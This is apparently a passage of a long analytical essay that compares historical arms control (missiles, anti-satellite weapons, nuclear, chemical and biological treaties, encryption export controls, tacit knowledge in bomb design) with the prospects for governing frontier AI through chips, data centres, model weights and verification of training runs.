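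Besides distinguishing military from civilian uses, inspectors may have to tell a banned weapon from a permitted one that resembles it. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* recounts how experts developed a detector that told the two apart by the neutrons their warheads emitted. How well inspectors can tell forbidden uses from permitted ones therefore depends partly on the available instruments, and a good instrument can sometimes replace a much more intrusive search.

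Forbidden uses of space technology became harder to tell from permitted ones, whereas with missiles the reverse happened. In 1967 the superpowers agreed not to put nuclear weapons in orbit. The agreement included no inspections because American officials were fairly confident that they could identify such weapons themselves. Cheating also had little appeal, since ballistic missiles were a better and cheaper way to deliver a warhead. During the 1970s, however, spacecraft became able to manoeuvre and dock, and a vehicle that can approach a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. Meanwhile, armies and companies came to depend on satellites for many more purposes.

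The superpowers tried to limit anti-satellite weapons in 1978–79, the early 1980s and 1987–89, and failed each time. In the first round, the Soviets repeatedly asked for the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle. The Americans insisted that the shuttle was not a weapon, but could not find a way to let the Soviets verify this. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that a comprehensive ban would be impossible to verify because so many other spacecraft could attack satellites. It added that inspections might expose sensitive information and harm civilian uses of space.

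The 1984 report is not strong evidence, because a government that did not want a ban would have had good reason to make the same argument. The Carter administration's records are more convincing, because it was seeking a ban and its senior officials still expected verification to be extremely difficult. The timing also supports Vaynman and Volpe's argument. In June 1979 the United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement on ballistic missiles while their anti-satellite talks were making no progress. The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, often blamed for the failure of those talks, came six months later. In the late 1980s the two governments worked out elaborate inspections for missiles but again failed to agree on anti-satellite weapons. A bad relationship between the superpowers cannot by itself explain why only the missile talks succeeded.

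### Reactors, chemical plants and laboratories

Nuclear technology shows that states can govern a technology even when its forbidden uses are hard to tell from its permitted ones. The plants that make fuel for power stations can also make material for bombs, and the work looks peaceful until a late stage. An American official said in 1967 that outsiders could often find a nuclear facility but could not usually tell what went on inside. The Non-Proliferation Treaty deals with this by forbidding very little. States without nuclear weapons promise not to make or acquire them, but they may enrich uranium if they let the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect their civilian facilities.

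Vaynman and Volpe argue that states accepted these inspections because nuclear plants are largely separate from the rest of the economy and the military. West German officials worried in 1967 that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets, but their worry was limited to nuclear technology. They also thought inspections would reduce Moscow's temptation to attack by showing that West Germany was not building a bomb. In the early 1990s, inspectors discovered how much Iraq had hidden. This led to stronger inspection rules in 1997, though these still confined inspectors largely to nuclear sites.

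Iraq also shows a limit of the theory, which is that a score for the technology alone leaves out differences between countries. Much of the technology was the same as in West Germany, but the Iraqi government had far more to fear from inspectors. Coe and Vaynman allow for this by treating the danger of an inspection as partly dependent on the country, and greatest where the government keeps many secrets and the army runs the relevant sites.

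Chemical and biological weapons are the hardest pair for Vaynman and Volpe to explain. Both are hard to distinguish from civilian products, and they get the same integration scores, low for military use and high for civilian use. Yet the Chemical Weapons Convention has some of the most intrusive inspections in arms control, while the Biological Weapons Convention has none.

A chemical weapons treaty had to cover thousands of industrial sites. Western governments would not sign one without mandatory inspections, which the Soviet Union accepted in 1987. Negotiators still had to protect commercial and military secrets. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives inspectors access to any site, but lets the host lock away data and cover sensitive equipment. Chemical companies were also used to government inspectors, and by the 1990s their basic methods were old enough that a competitor would learn little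 from a visit.

Inspections would have exposed many more secrets in biotechnology. The drafters of the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention left them out because the Soviet Union would have found them too intrusive and checking so many laboratories would have been impractical. The United States had already decided to abandon its own biological weapons and assumed that other countries would see as little benefit in them. The Soviet Union disagreed and ran a secret programme. Industry opposition later helped to defeat attempts to add inspections. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that having no treaty might have been better, but Trager's view that the treaty made biological weapons much less important is at least as plausible.

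Vaynman and Volpe fit both cases into their scheme by asking whether military or commercial concerns weighed more heavily. They put chemicals in the detection zone and biology after 1953 in the dead zone. That is a reasonable reading of the history, but nobody could have made the assignment from the scores. The difference between the two industries seems to have been how much they still had to hide, which depends on how fast a field is changing and how widely people use it.

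### How far to trust the theory

Vaynman and Volpe themselves scored the technologies, recorded the outcomes and judged whether each episode supported their theory. They rated 23 of the 29 episodes as strong support, one as moderate, five as neutral and none as evidence against. They published their codebook and case histories so others can check the scores, which is more than most lists of properties offer. It would be a better test if an independent group scored the technologies without knowing the outcomes.

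Some of the ratings look generous. Vaynman and Volpe count motor vehicles as strong support because they are indistinguishable and widespread and no agreement limits them, but the table of outcomes records no attempt to negotiate one. Early firearms and hypersonic vehicles also have no recorded negotiations, and Vaynman and Volpe call the evidence from those two cases neutral. Leaving out all three reduces the indistinguishable group to 4 agreements in 8 episodes, which narrows the contrast with 18 out of 18 but does not eliminate it.

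The choice of dates for the periods is a more serious worry. For four of the five technologies that Vaynman and Volpe split into periods, the outcome changes along with the score. Missiles and firearms go from no agreement to several, while space and drones go from an agreement to none. We would see this pattern if distinguishability mattered, but also if the researchers had looked for a change in the technology near the time when the negotiations turned out differently. This objection is weakest for missiles, because intelligence analysts described the change at the time. The 1970 boundary for space is less exact, since the shuttle did not fly until 1981.

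Vaynman and Volpe do not claim that arms control depends only on technology. Vaynman's later book, *Enemies in Agreement*, argues that uncertainty from domestic political change, such as a new leader or social unrest, can make arms control possible between adversaries, according to a summary by New Books Network (2026). That would help explain when rivals negotiate, but distinguishability better explains why they could limit one weapon and not another in the same year and with the same leaders.

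### Where frontier AI stands

Vaynman and Volpe predict that efforts to control military AI will face "insurmountable challenges". A military AI system may look just like a civilian one, with any sign of its purpose buried in its code. Checking would require access to its inner workings, which states would refuse because the same AI will support many other weapons and products. They recommend rules about behaviour instead, even though an observer can detect a violation only after the damage is done.

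The forecast goes beyond Vaynman and Volpe's evidence in one respect. Their dataset excludes technologies that only enable or improve weapons, such as electricity and satellite navigation, partly because states have had little reason to limit them. They describe AI as an enabling technology, so their rules would exclude much of it. In the appendix, they do score high-performance computers as an example of an excluded technology, rating them low on distinguishability and high on integration.

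The forecast also assumes that the rule would separate military from civilian AI. A rule could instead cover the training of all very large models, so that an inspector would not have to work out what a model was for. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare any training run that used more than a set amount of computation and allow it to be monitored. Clusters of thousands of advanced chips are fairly easy to see because they need power, cooling and networking.

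Redrawing the rule this way solves only part of the problem. Daley notes that one cluster may serve commercial products, scientific research, intelligence analysis and military programmes. To confirm that a run stayed below the threshold, a monitor might want to know how many chips the site has, how they are connected and how busy they are. Those facts would also show how quickly the country could mobilise its computing power and where its bottlenecks lie. Records of chip use might also reveal the timing of a laboratory's experiments, especially to an analyst who combined them with satellite images, hiring data and publications.

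AI makes this worse by improving the analysis of monitoring data. The tools that detect a forbidden run can also extract unrelated secrets, including from data that a rival stored years earlier. A state that fears this will share less, which leaves more doubt about its compliance. Domestic opponents of the agreement can then use that doubt to demand more access, which renews the fear of spying. Better monitoring can therefore make an agreement harder to reach. Daley argues persuasively for the direction of these effects, but nobody has measured their strength.

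How much doubt governments will accept is partly a political choice. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to check a ban on all nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, but this limitation did not determine either number. The treaty signed later that year left out underground tests, the kind that would have needed inspections. An AI agreement might likewise cover only what outsiders can check. Both sides would also have to want it, and Daley concedes that a state expecting a lasting advantage from its lead would have no reason to warn a rival.

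Daley mainly proposes what he calls filterability, which means designing the monitoring so that it can confirm compliance without revealing much else, and so that the inspected side can check what information left the site. According to MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute ran a small demonstration in August 2026, testing Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite inside a secure enclave, an isolated part of a computer whose contents outsiders cannot read. Google did not see the test questions, and the evaluators did not see the model weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. The hardware let both parties approve the code before the encrypted questions and weights went in.

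This shows that an inspector can learn something about a model without obtaining a copy. But the evaluators were testing the safety of a lightweight model from a company that had agreed to take part, and the enclave belonged to Google. An agreement between rival states would have to work even when one was trying to cheat, and establish how much computing each had done.

Other recent work addresses computing more directly. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the traffic between a whole cluster and the outside world, which would provide evidence about how its operator used the chips. The method does not cover clusters a state fails to declare. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that controls built into hardware are feasible in principle but that some are much less mature than others. *Verifying Restrictions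 on Frontier AI Research* (2026) explores ways to verify limits on research itself, and warns that publishing these methods could help people evade them.

The prospects are worse for AI in weapons. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) estimates that, with a serious effort, states could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years by installing special-purpose hardware and building a data centre that both sides trust. But it expects severe political obstacles to detailed rules on mobile devices such as weapons. Inspectors also have no equivalent yet of the neutron detector that told the two Soviet missiles apart. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* notes that methods for interpreting a model's internal workings are not mature enough to give evidence that all experts would accept.

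In late 2026, frontier AI has low distinguishability for rules about the purpose of a finished model, and moderate to high distinguishability for rules about large training runs at known sites. Integration is high in civilian life and rising in the armed forces as defence contractors partner with the leading AI companies. A ban on military uses falls in the dead zone. A requirement to declare large training runs is closer to the disclosure zone, where states have often reached agreements, though mostly by watching from outside or restricting inspections. Satellites can find a large data centre, but they cannot show what its chips are computing.

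## Physical inputs and information that can be copied

A trained model is a file, so satellites cannot find it the way they can find a data centre, which is a large building full of hot machines. Tucker called this difference embodiment.

An owner can count a physical thing, guard it and refuse to sell it. If a thief takes ten kilograms of plutonium from a plant, the plant has ten kilograms less. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency look for such losses with a simple sum:

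material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If the amount of material unaccounted for is well above the expected measurement error, somebody may have taken some. This check can't detect the theft of information, because a thief who copies a design leaves the original in place. A copy costs almost nothing, and whoever holds it can make more. Once thousands of people have read a formula, nobody can recover it the way police have recovered smuggled uranium.

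Physical form alone does not make a technology easy to control. Land mines spread widely because many countries could make them cheaply. Control is much easier when there is also a chokepoint.

### RAND's four histories

*Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), written for the American research organisation RAND, compares nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. It concludes that nonphysical assets are far harder to govern than physical ones. Secrecy rules and intellectual property law are often necessary but seldom enough, and effective controls have mostly focused on physical things.

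Nuclear technology, a relative success, and encryption, a "cautionary tale", both fit this finding well. The internet partly fits it. The US government paid for the early research and then deliberately handed control to private bodies. It did exert some control through the physical equipment that carried the traffic. It also asked the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes the internet's technical standards, to change them so that officials could intercept messages more easily, but the engineers refused.

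Genetic engineering fits this pattern worst. In the 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, and some feared that an altered microbe might cause cancer. Leading scientists called for a halt to the riskiest experiments, and laboratories around the world complied, without anyone having to withhold a scarce material, until a 1975 conference at Asilomar, California, agreed on safety conditions. The researchers were few, knew one another and expected the halt to be short. By 2018 that consensus had weakened. A Chinese scientist announced the first babies with edited genomes, in breach of Chinese regulations, and other researchers had known about the work without stopping it. Shared norms can therefore restrain the use of knowledge for a while, but they don't prevent a researcher who rejects them from going ahead.

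Vermeer chose the four technologies mainly because influential people were proposing them as models for AI, so they are not a fair sample. Nuclear technology and encryption also differ in cost, danger and number of users, and the same problem weakens Harris's comparison. Comparing what happened to the physical and informational parts of a single technology is more informative.

### Fissile material

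A nuclear weapon needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Natural uranium contains only about 0.7 percent of the isotope uranium-235, and bomb makers usually want around 90 percent. The two main isotopes are chemically almost identical and differ in mass by little more than 1 percent, so separating them takes a large and specialised plant. Making plutonium requires a reactor, and then another plant to extract it from intensely radioactive fuel. The International Atomic Energy Agency assumes that a first bomb needs about 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 8 kilograms of plutonium.

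Most of the effort of building the first bombs went into producing this material. The Manhattan Project cost the United States about $1.9 billion, and more than four-fifths of that paid for the production sites at Oak Ridge and Hanford. Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the weapons, accounted for about 4 percent.

Much of the information about how to build nuclear weapons became public. In August 1945, days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the US government published the Smyth Report, which explained the physics and the general methods of production. In the 1960s the Livermore weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists with no access to secrets to design a bomb from public sources, and within three years they had a design that experts considered workable. In 1979 the government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb. It dropped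 the case after a newspaper printed similar information.

None of these publications enabled anyone to build a bomb, because readers still lacked plutonium or enriched uranium. Few countries could supply the means of making these materials, and by Harris's count this was still true in 2016. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974 using plutonium from a reactor supplied by Canada, the main supplier countries began to coordinate their export conditions. For nuclear weapons, controls on information failed repeatedly, while controls on material held up fairly well.

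Governments can also misjudge where the chokepoint is. General Leslie Groves, who directed the Manhattan Project, tried to buy up the world's supply of uranium ore and thought the Soviet Union might need twenty years to build a bomb. The Soviets found ore in Central Asia and eastern Germany and tested a bomb in 1949. Spies had given them the design of the American plutonium bomb, which saved them time, but they still had to build reactors and processing plants to turn ore into bomb material, and that industrial capacity was scarcer than the ore.

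Some nuclear material can escape control even where a real chokepoint exists. A plant that separates eight tonnes of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1 percent could lose 80 kilograms, enough for ten bombs, without the loss showing clearly in the inspectors' accounts. Gas centrifuges later made enrichment plants smaller and easier to hide. Scarcity also only partly explains why so few countries have nuclear weapons. Vermeer notes that dozens of countries could make or acquire them but only ten ever have, including South Africa, which dismantled its arsenal. For countries with advanced nuclear industries, such as Japan and Germany, alliances and treaties probably matter more than a shortage of material.

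### The attempt to control encryption

An encryption program uses a mathematical procedure and a key, which is a long number, to scramble a message. Anyone who knows the procedure and can program can write one without needing a scarce material like plutonium.

Until the 1970s the US government had a near-monopoly on cryptography. Then businesses began to need protection for computer data, and academics with government grants invented public-key cryptography. Under older systems two people had to share a secret key before they could communicate securely. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman showed how two strangers could agree on a secret key over a tapped line. A year later three researchers at MIT devised RSA, in which each user publishes one key for encrypting messages and keeps another secret for decrypting them. As far as anyone could tell, working out the second key from the first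 required factoring an enormous number.

The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and breaks codes, feared that these methods would spread abroad. Vermeer describes how the agency tried and failed to make the National Science Foundation stop funding the research, then turned to the rules on arms exports. In 1977, Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee, wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers to warn that a symposium on cryptography could break those rules, but he signed the letter as a private member of the institute. The press portrayed the agency as harassing scientists, and Congress held hearings.

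In 1979 the NSA began to discuss the problem publicly with universities. The two sides agreed that some security review of research was legitimate but should have limits, and researchers began voluntarily sending the agency their papers before publication. Vermeer counts this as an early success and credits it to that agreement.

However, the central ideas were already public, since *Scientific American* had described RSA in August 1977. Stricter secrecy in America might not have kept them from the public anyway. Mathematicians at GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA, had worked out essentially the same methods between 1970 and 1974. Britain kept the work secret until 1997, but the Americans discovered the methods independently.

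Controls on products lasted longer. The government classed encryption as a munition, and from 1992 it gave quick export approval to ordinary software only if its keys were no longer than 40 bits. A key of *n* bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so a 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion, and each extra bit doubles the work of trying them all. In 1995 Damien Doligez, a French researcher, found a 40-bit key in eight days, using about 120 workstations and a few larger computers. Within the United States, companies could freely sell software with 128-bit keys, which have about 3 × 10²⁶ times as many possible values.

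Free software let people get round the limit. In 1991 Philip Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, released PGP (Pretty Good Privacy), which gave anyone with a personal computer strong encryption for email. Users posted it online, and copies soon reached other countries. The Customs Service began a criminal investigation of Zimmermann in 1993, and prosecutors dropped it three years later without bringing charges. During the investigation, MIT Press published the program's source code as a book, because the export rules did not cover printed matter. In 1997 Zimmermann's company exported a later version as more than 6,000 printed pages, which volunteers in Europe scanned and turned back into a working program.

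The Clinton administration tried to create a chokepoint in hardware. The Clipper chip, announced in April 1993, would encrypt telephone calls with a strong secret algorithm, while two government agencies each held half of the chip's key and could release it for an authorised wiretap. In 1994 Matt Blaze of AT&T Bell Laboratories found that a user could bypass this arrangement. The chip used a value only 16 bits long to check that the wiretap information was genuine, so a forger needed about 65,000 attempts, which took less than an hour. The larger problem was that customers could get encryption elsewhere without a spare key for the government, and few people outside the government bought the telephones.

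The rules were also challenged in court. In 1994 the State Department decided that a textbook containing encryption code could leave the country but that a disk with the same code could not. Philip Karn, an engineer, sued over this decision and lost in a district court. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, sued because he wanted to publish an encryption program. In 1996 a federal judge held in his case that source code was speech protected by the First Amendment, and an appeals panel upheld the decision in 1999. The full appeals court agreed to rehear the case, but the government changed the rules before the rehearing.

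By then foreign firms had filled part of the market. In 1999 Lance Hoffman and colleagues at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, at least 167 of which used strong algorithms. The US National Academies had concluded in 1996 that the advantages of wider encryption outweighed the disadvantages. Later in 1996 the government moved commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department, and allowed exports with 56-bit keys if the seller promised to develop a way for officials to recover the keys. It dropped that condition in 1998. In January 2000 it allowed companies to export mass-market products with keys of any length after a single review, except to a few embargoed countries.

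### Copying and commercial pressure

The export control failed if it was meant to keep strong encryption from foreign governments and criminals who wanted it. Vermeer judges that motivated users could get it anyway, and they were presumably the people the NSA worried about most. Copying explains this part of the failure, because one programmer with no export licence put the technology permanently beyond the government's control.

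The government kept its export rules for almost nine years after PGP appeared, so copying does not explain why it gave up when it did. During those years the rules still worked on companies, because they had offices, customers and executives that prosecutors could reach. Netscape, for example, sold a browser with 128-bit keys at home and shipped one with 40-bit keys abroad. The policy did more harm as the 1990s went on, because banks, hospitals and online shops came to need encryption and American software firms lost sales to foreign competitors that had no such limits. Researchers could copy an algorithm just as easily in 1980, but there was little commercial demand for encryption then, and the voluntary review continued to work.

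Copying let determined people evade the encryption controls, and commercial pressure then led the government to abandon them. The history of hydrogen bomb designs supports this distinction. The designs are also information, and the government dropped its case against *The Progressive* once similar information was in print. But no large industry needed to sell the designs, so the United States still classifies them. The courts also contributed to the end of the encryption controls, and embodiment helps to explain their role. People can print and read source code, so a judge could treat it as speech.

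Vermeer thinks the controls very likely limited the worldwide spread of strong encryption. Most people use whatever their software provides, so for much of the 1990s ordinary users outside the United States had keys that an intelligence agency could break easily. This helped an agency that collected messages in bulk, even if careful targets escaped surveillance. The restrictions also slowed the use of encryption within the United States. Engineers built weak "export-grade" options into technical standards, and these options remained there long after the policy ended. They caused serious vulnerabilities in web security that came to light in 2015, and contributed to others found in 2023 in a radio system that emergency services use.

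### The cryptography dispute of 2026

In 2026 the NSA again asked researchers to hold back work on cryptography, but this time they worked for AI companies and were studying how to break codes. According to VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, at least three companies told the government that their models were advancing unexpectedly fast on the relevant mathematics. The companies had not broken encryption, but they believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The government asked them to pause. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China might steal the results.

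Accounts differ on how fully the companies complied. VandeHei found it unclear whether all of them had paused. *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, cites unnamed sources who said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had paused, Anthropic since October and Google in November. They also said the NSA was considering security clearances for people who do such research, limits on what customers could do with commercial models, and a right to see important findings first. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them.

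On 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic announced in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic 2026). The weaknesses posed no immediate threat and did not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. The companies did not mention a pause. They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or say exactly when they made the discoveries. Anthropic had been more open earlier in the year, when its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* described improved attacks on a proposed signature scheme and on a reduced version of a widely used cipher. Those attacks affected no system in use, so publishing them carried much less risk.

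The day before the statement, Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer at MIT, supported careful disclosure but opposed slowing research in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026). She argued that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her argument has good support. GCHQ's secrecy did not stop Diffie and Hellman from discovering public-key cryptography, and in 2026 two companies found weaknesses independently.

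The NSA does have an advantage that it lacked in 1977. Anyone with mathematical training could work on public-key cryptography then, whereas the recent discoveries came from unreleased models that very few companies can build. Secrecy about a weakness also only has to last until people stop relying on the vulnerable systems, while the export controls were supposed to last indefinitely. OpenAI and Anthropic plan to move their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027. Many other organisations will take longer, and messages that spies have already recorded will stay vulnerable. Still, a delay of a year or two could be valuable, and the history of encryption suggests that controls on information can sometimes achieve one.

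### Chips

Frontier AI depends on two physical inputs, chips and data centres, and two kinds of information, model weights and methods. Of these, chips are the most similar to fissile material. The American company Nvidia designs most of the leading chips, and a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures them with lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML can supply.

The United States has restricted China's access to advanced chips and chip-making equipment since October 2022. These controls have greatly limited Chinese production. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, produces about one twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia. They expect Huawei to improve considerably by 2030 but not to catch up, because the controls limit the most important ways it could expand.

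Chinese companies have also obtained American chips illegally. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, according to Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*. This evidence is suggestive rather than conclusive, because mismatched trade figures can have innocent causes. It exists only because servers are physical goods that pass through customs, and copying a file would have left no such record.

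Renting chips was a bigger gap in the law. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs American export controls, advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore legally rent chips in Malaysia that it was not allowed to buy. Megaspeed, a nominally Singaporean company, bought at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia servers to rent to Alibaba and other Chinese firms. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power.

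A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 tries to close this gap. Its stated purpose is to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round the existing restrictions (BIS, 2026). An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China or certain other countries (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. This equals roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips, which rate about 15,800 each. The rule adds up the capacity of linked data centres, and it applies when a data centre changes customers after the chips arrive. It also requires licences for sending the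 chips to five more countries, including Malaysia and Singapore.

Whether this will work depends on how well exporters and data centres can identify who really owns their customers, which shell companies can hide. But rented computing is easier to control than smuggled chips in one respect, because the data centre keeps the hardware and can cut the customer off.

### Data centres

Large data centres are hard to hide. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, used satellite images to estimate the capacity of a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia. They counted the cooling units and calculated how much heat these could remove, which gave about 286 megawatts of computing equipment in four buildings. They left out another group of nearly identical buildings because its cooling was too sparse for AI chips. Visible vapour and turning fans suggested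 which buildings were running.

Figures on Huawei's chip sales then gave an estimate of about 113,000 operating Huawei chips at the site, equivalent to 81,000 H100s (90 percent confidence interval: 36,000 to 141,000). That is about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The site is among the largest that Cottier and Bye found in China.

The interval is narrow enough for outsiders to tell a site of this size from Colossus 2 with confidence, but too wide for them to verify a limit of, say, 80,000 chips to within 10 percent. The 7 percent figure compares two sites, not two countries. It leaves out the smuggled and rented chips that Grunewald estimates, so it probably overstates China's overall disadvantage.

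### Weights and methods

The November rule also removed the export classification for model weights. The Biden administration had created that classification in January 2025 as part of a wider rule, which the Trump administration announced four months later it would not enforce. American export policy has therefore tightened controls on physical inputs while dropping this control on model weights, which people can copy.

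A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fits on a one-terabyte drive. A company that keeps the weights on its own guarded servers is still a chokepoint of sorts, because only it can grant access, but a single leak ends that control. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA models to approved researchers, and about a week later somebody posted them on a public forum. Meta sent removal requests, but copies went on circulating. Meta later released the weights of newer models publicly, and several companies, many of them Chinese, now do the same. Anyone can download these open-weight models, and their developers cannot recall the copies.

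A competitor can also copy some of a model's abilities without its weights by training another model on its answers, which is called distillation. In March 2023, researchers at Stanford University generated 52,000 examples with an OpenAI model for less than $500 and used them to train a small LLaMA model. The result, called Alpaca, followed simple instructions about as well as the OpenAI model. Later that year, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* found that such imitations captured a model's style much better than its knowledge. Distillation works better when the model being trained is already strong. In January 2025, OpenAI said it had evidence that the Chinese company DeepSeek had used outputs from OpenAI's models in this way. A company can block suspicious accounts, but it still has to show its model's answers to paying customers.

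A method cannot be controlled once it is published. Google researchers described the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in a public paper in 2017, and competitors have used it since. Companies now keep many of their newer methods secret, but employees who change jobs take what they know with them.

| Layer | Who can supply it | What outsiders can count | After it escapes | Governability on this property |
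|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Very few firms | Sales and trade records, with gaps | Owners can end rentals but seldom recover smuggled chips | High, but leaking |
| Large data centres | Governments and large firms | Location and approximate capacity | Still visible, and still in need of power and new chips | High |
| Secret weights | A few companies | Nothing | Copies are permanent | Moderate until the first leak |
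| Open weights | Anyone with a copy | Nothing reliable | Copies are permanent | Very low |
| Published methods | Anyone who reads them | Nothing | Readers cannot unlearn them | Very low |

Controls on physical inputs limit the spread of nuclear weapons more than the spread of AI. Every bomb needs its own kilograms of plutonium or uranium, so limiting the material also limits the number of bombs. An AI developer needs a vast number of chips to train a frontier model, but only has to train it once, and anyone with access to the weights can then copy them for almost nothing. Controls on chips can therefore limit who trains new frontier models and how many copies a user can run at once, but not how many people hold a model whose weights are already public.

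## Skills that cannot be written down

A government that steals complete plans for a weapon may still be unable to build it, often for lack of tacit knowledge, the skill that comes only from practice and personal contact. The chemist Michael Polanyi, who developed the idea in the mid-twentieth century, wrote that "we can know more than we can tell".

*Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, a 2013 article by Dennis in a CIA journal, gives the example of the cyclotron, an early particle accelerator. Ernest Lawrence's group at Berkeley published many papers about it, but physicists elsewhere often could not build one without help from someone who had worked there. Merle Tuve, one of the best experimental physicists of the 1930s, hired a Berkeley graduate to make sure he succeeded.

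A team without anyone who already has the skill has to learn it by trial and error, which takes time and money. The team also has to stay together, because it loses the skill when its members leave.

Equipment can eventually replace some tacit knowledge. When the polymerase chain reaction was new, a laboratory typically depended on one technician with "golden hands" who could make it work. Companies later built most of that skill into machines, and users now need training only on the machine.

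### The nuclear weapon designers

In 1995, the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi published the best-known study of tacit knowledge in weapons work, which MacKenzie reprinted in *Knowing Machines* (1996). They asked whether the public physics of the bomb and a good diagram would be enough to build one. They drew on the history of Los Alamos, interviews with more than 40 current and retired staff of the two American design laboratories, and the records of later nuclear programmes.

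Physicists underestimated the work that would be needed at Los Alamos. Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, told a colleague that designing the bomb would be easy once there was enough plutonium. The first plan for the laboratory, in late 1942, provided for 43 people, including five secretaries. Less than three years later, the technical staff numbered about 3,000. Most of the unexpected work was practical engineering.

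Forty years on, the designers had powerful computers, but they told MacKenzie and Spinardi that their programs left out important parts of the physics. They relied on judgement to decide when to trust a result. A new designer needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to become fully trained, and the United States had only about 50 to 70 good ones in the late 1980s. One designer had tried and failed to put the craft into a classified textbook. Factory workers had similar knowledge, because they had learned to fill the gaps that the specifications always left.

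The designers had a motive for stressing judgement formed by testing, because many of them opposed a ban on nuclear tests and the need for such judgement was one of their arguments. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge this motive but report that the minority of designers who favoured a ban did not deny the role of tacit knowledge either.

The history of later programmes does not depend on anyone's testimony. The table gives the five best-documented cases from their study.

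| Programme | Work began | First test | Years | Significant contact with earlier designers | Tried to copy an earlier bomb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | No | No |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | No | Yes |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | No | No |
| China | About 1955 | 1964 | 9 | No | No |

All the later atomic bomb programmes took longer than the first, although their scientists knew that a bomb was possible and much of the science was public. The Soviet team had a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs, but its leader, Yuli Khariton, later said that Soviet scientists still had to do all the same calculations and experiments. When he asked for 70 people, officials wondered why the project needed so many, but it eventually needed many times that number. The British had scientists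 who had worked at Los Alamos, but also found they could not simply reproduce the American bomb.

However, the same table supports the main objection to the study, that countries succeeded without much contact. The Soviet Union, France and China all built a bomb although they had little personal contact with anyone who had designed one. Fuchs's description did help the Soviet team, and Soviet advisers left some useful data behind in China. The first tests of the overseas programmes all seem to have worked. Britain had the most contact and still took a year longer than the Soviet Union. Stalin gave the Soviet project very high priority, while other parts of the British government were reluctant to release skilled staff. Each country also had to produce its own plutonium or enriched uranium, so the dates do not show how long the design work alone would have taken. MacKenzie and Spinardi concede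 both points.

A frequently cited American example is also weaker evidence than it looks. The Livermore laboratory, founded in 1952, had access to Los Alamos's written results, yet its first two tests failed, and one left the test tower standing. Dennis treats this as evidence that documents are not enough. But Livermore had deliberately avoided copying Los Alamos, and its new approach might have failed even with experienced designers.

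MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded from this that the world could partly "uninvent" nuclear weapons. If states stopped designing and testing them, the experienced people would retire and die, and a later government would have to redo much of the work even with complete records. A three-year voluntary pause in testing that began in 1958 gave a small sign of this. Some senior staff left, and those who stayed came to trust their computer programs more. Tests after the pause showed that they had seriously underestimated the effects of ageing on many weapons.

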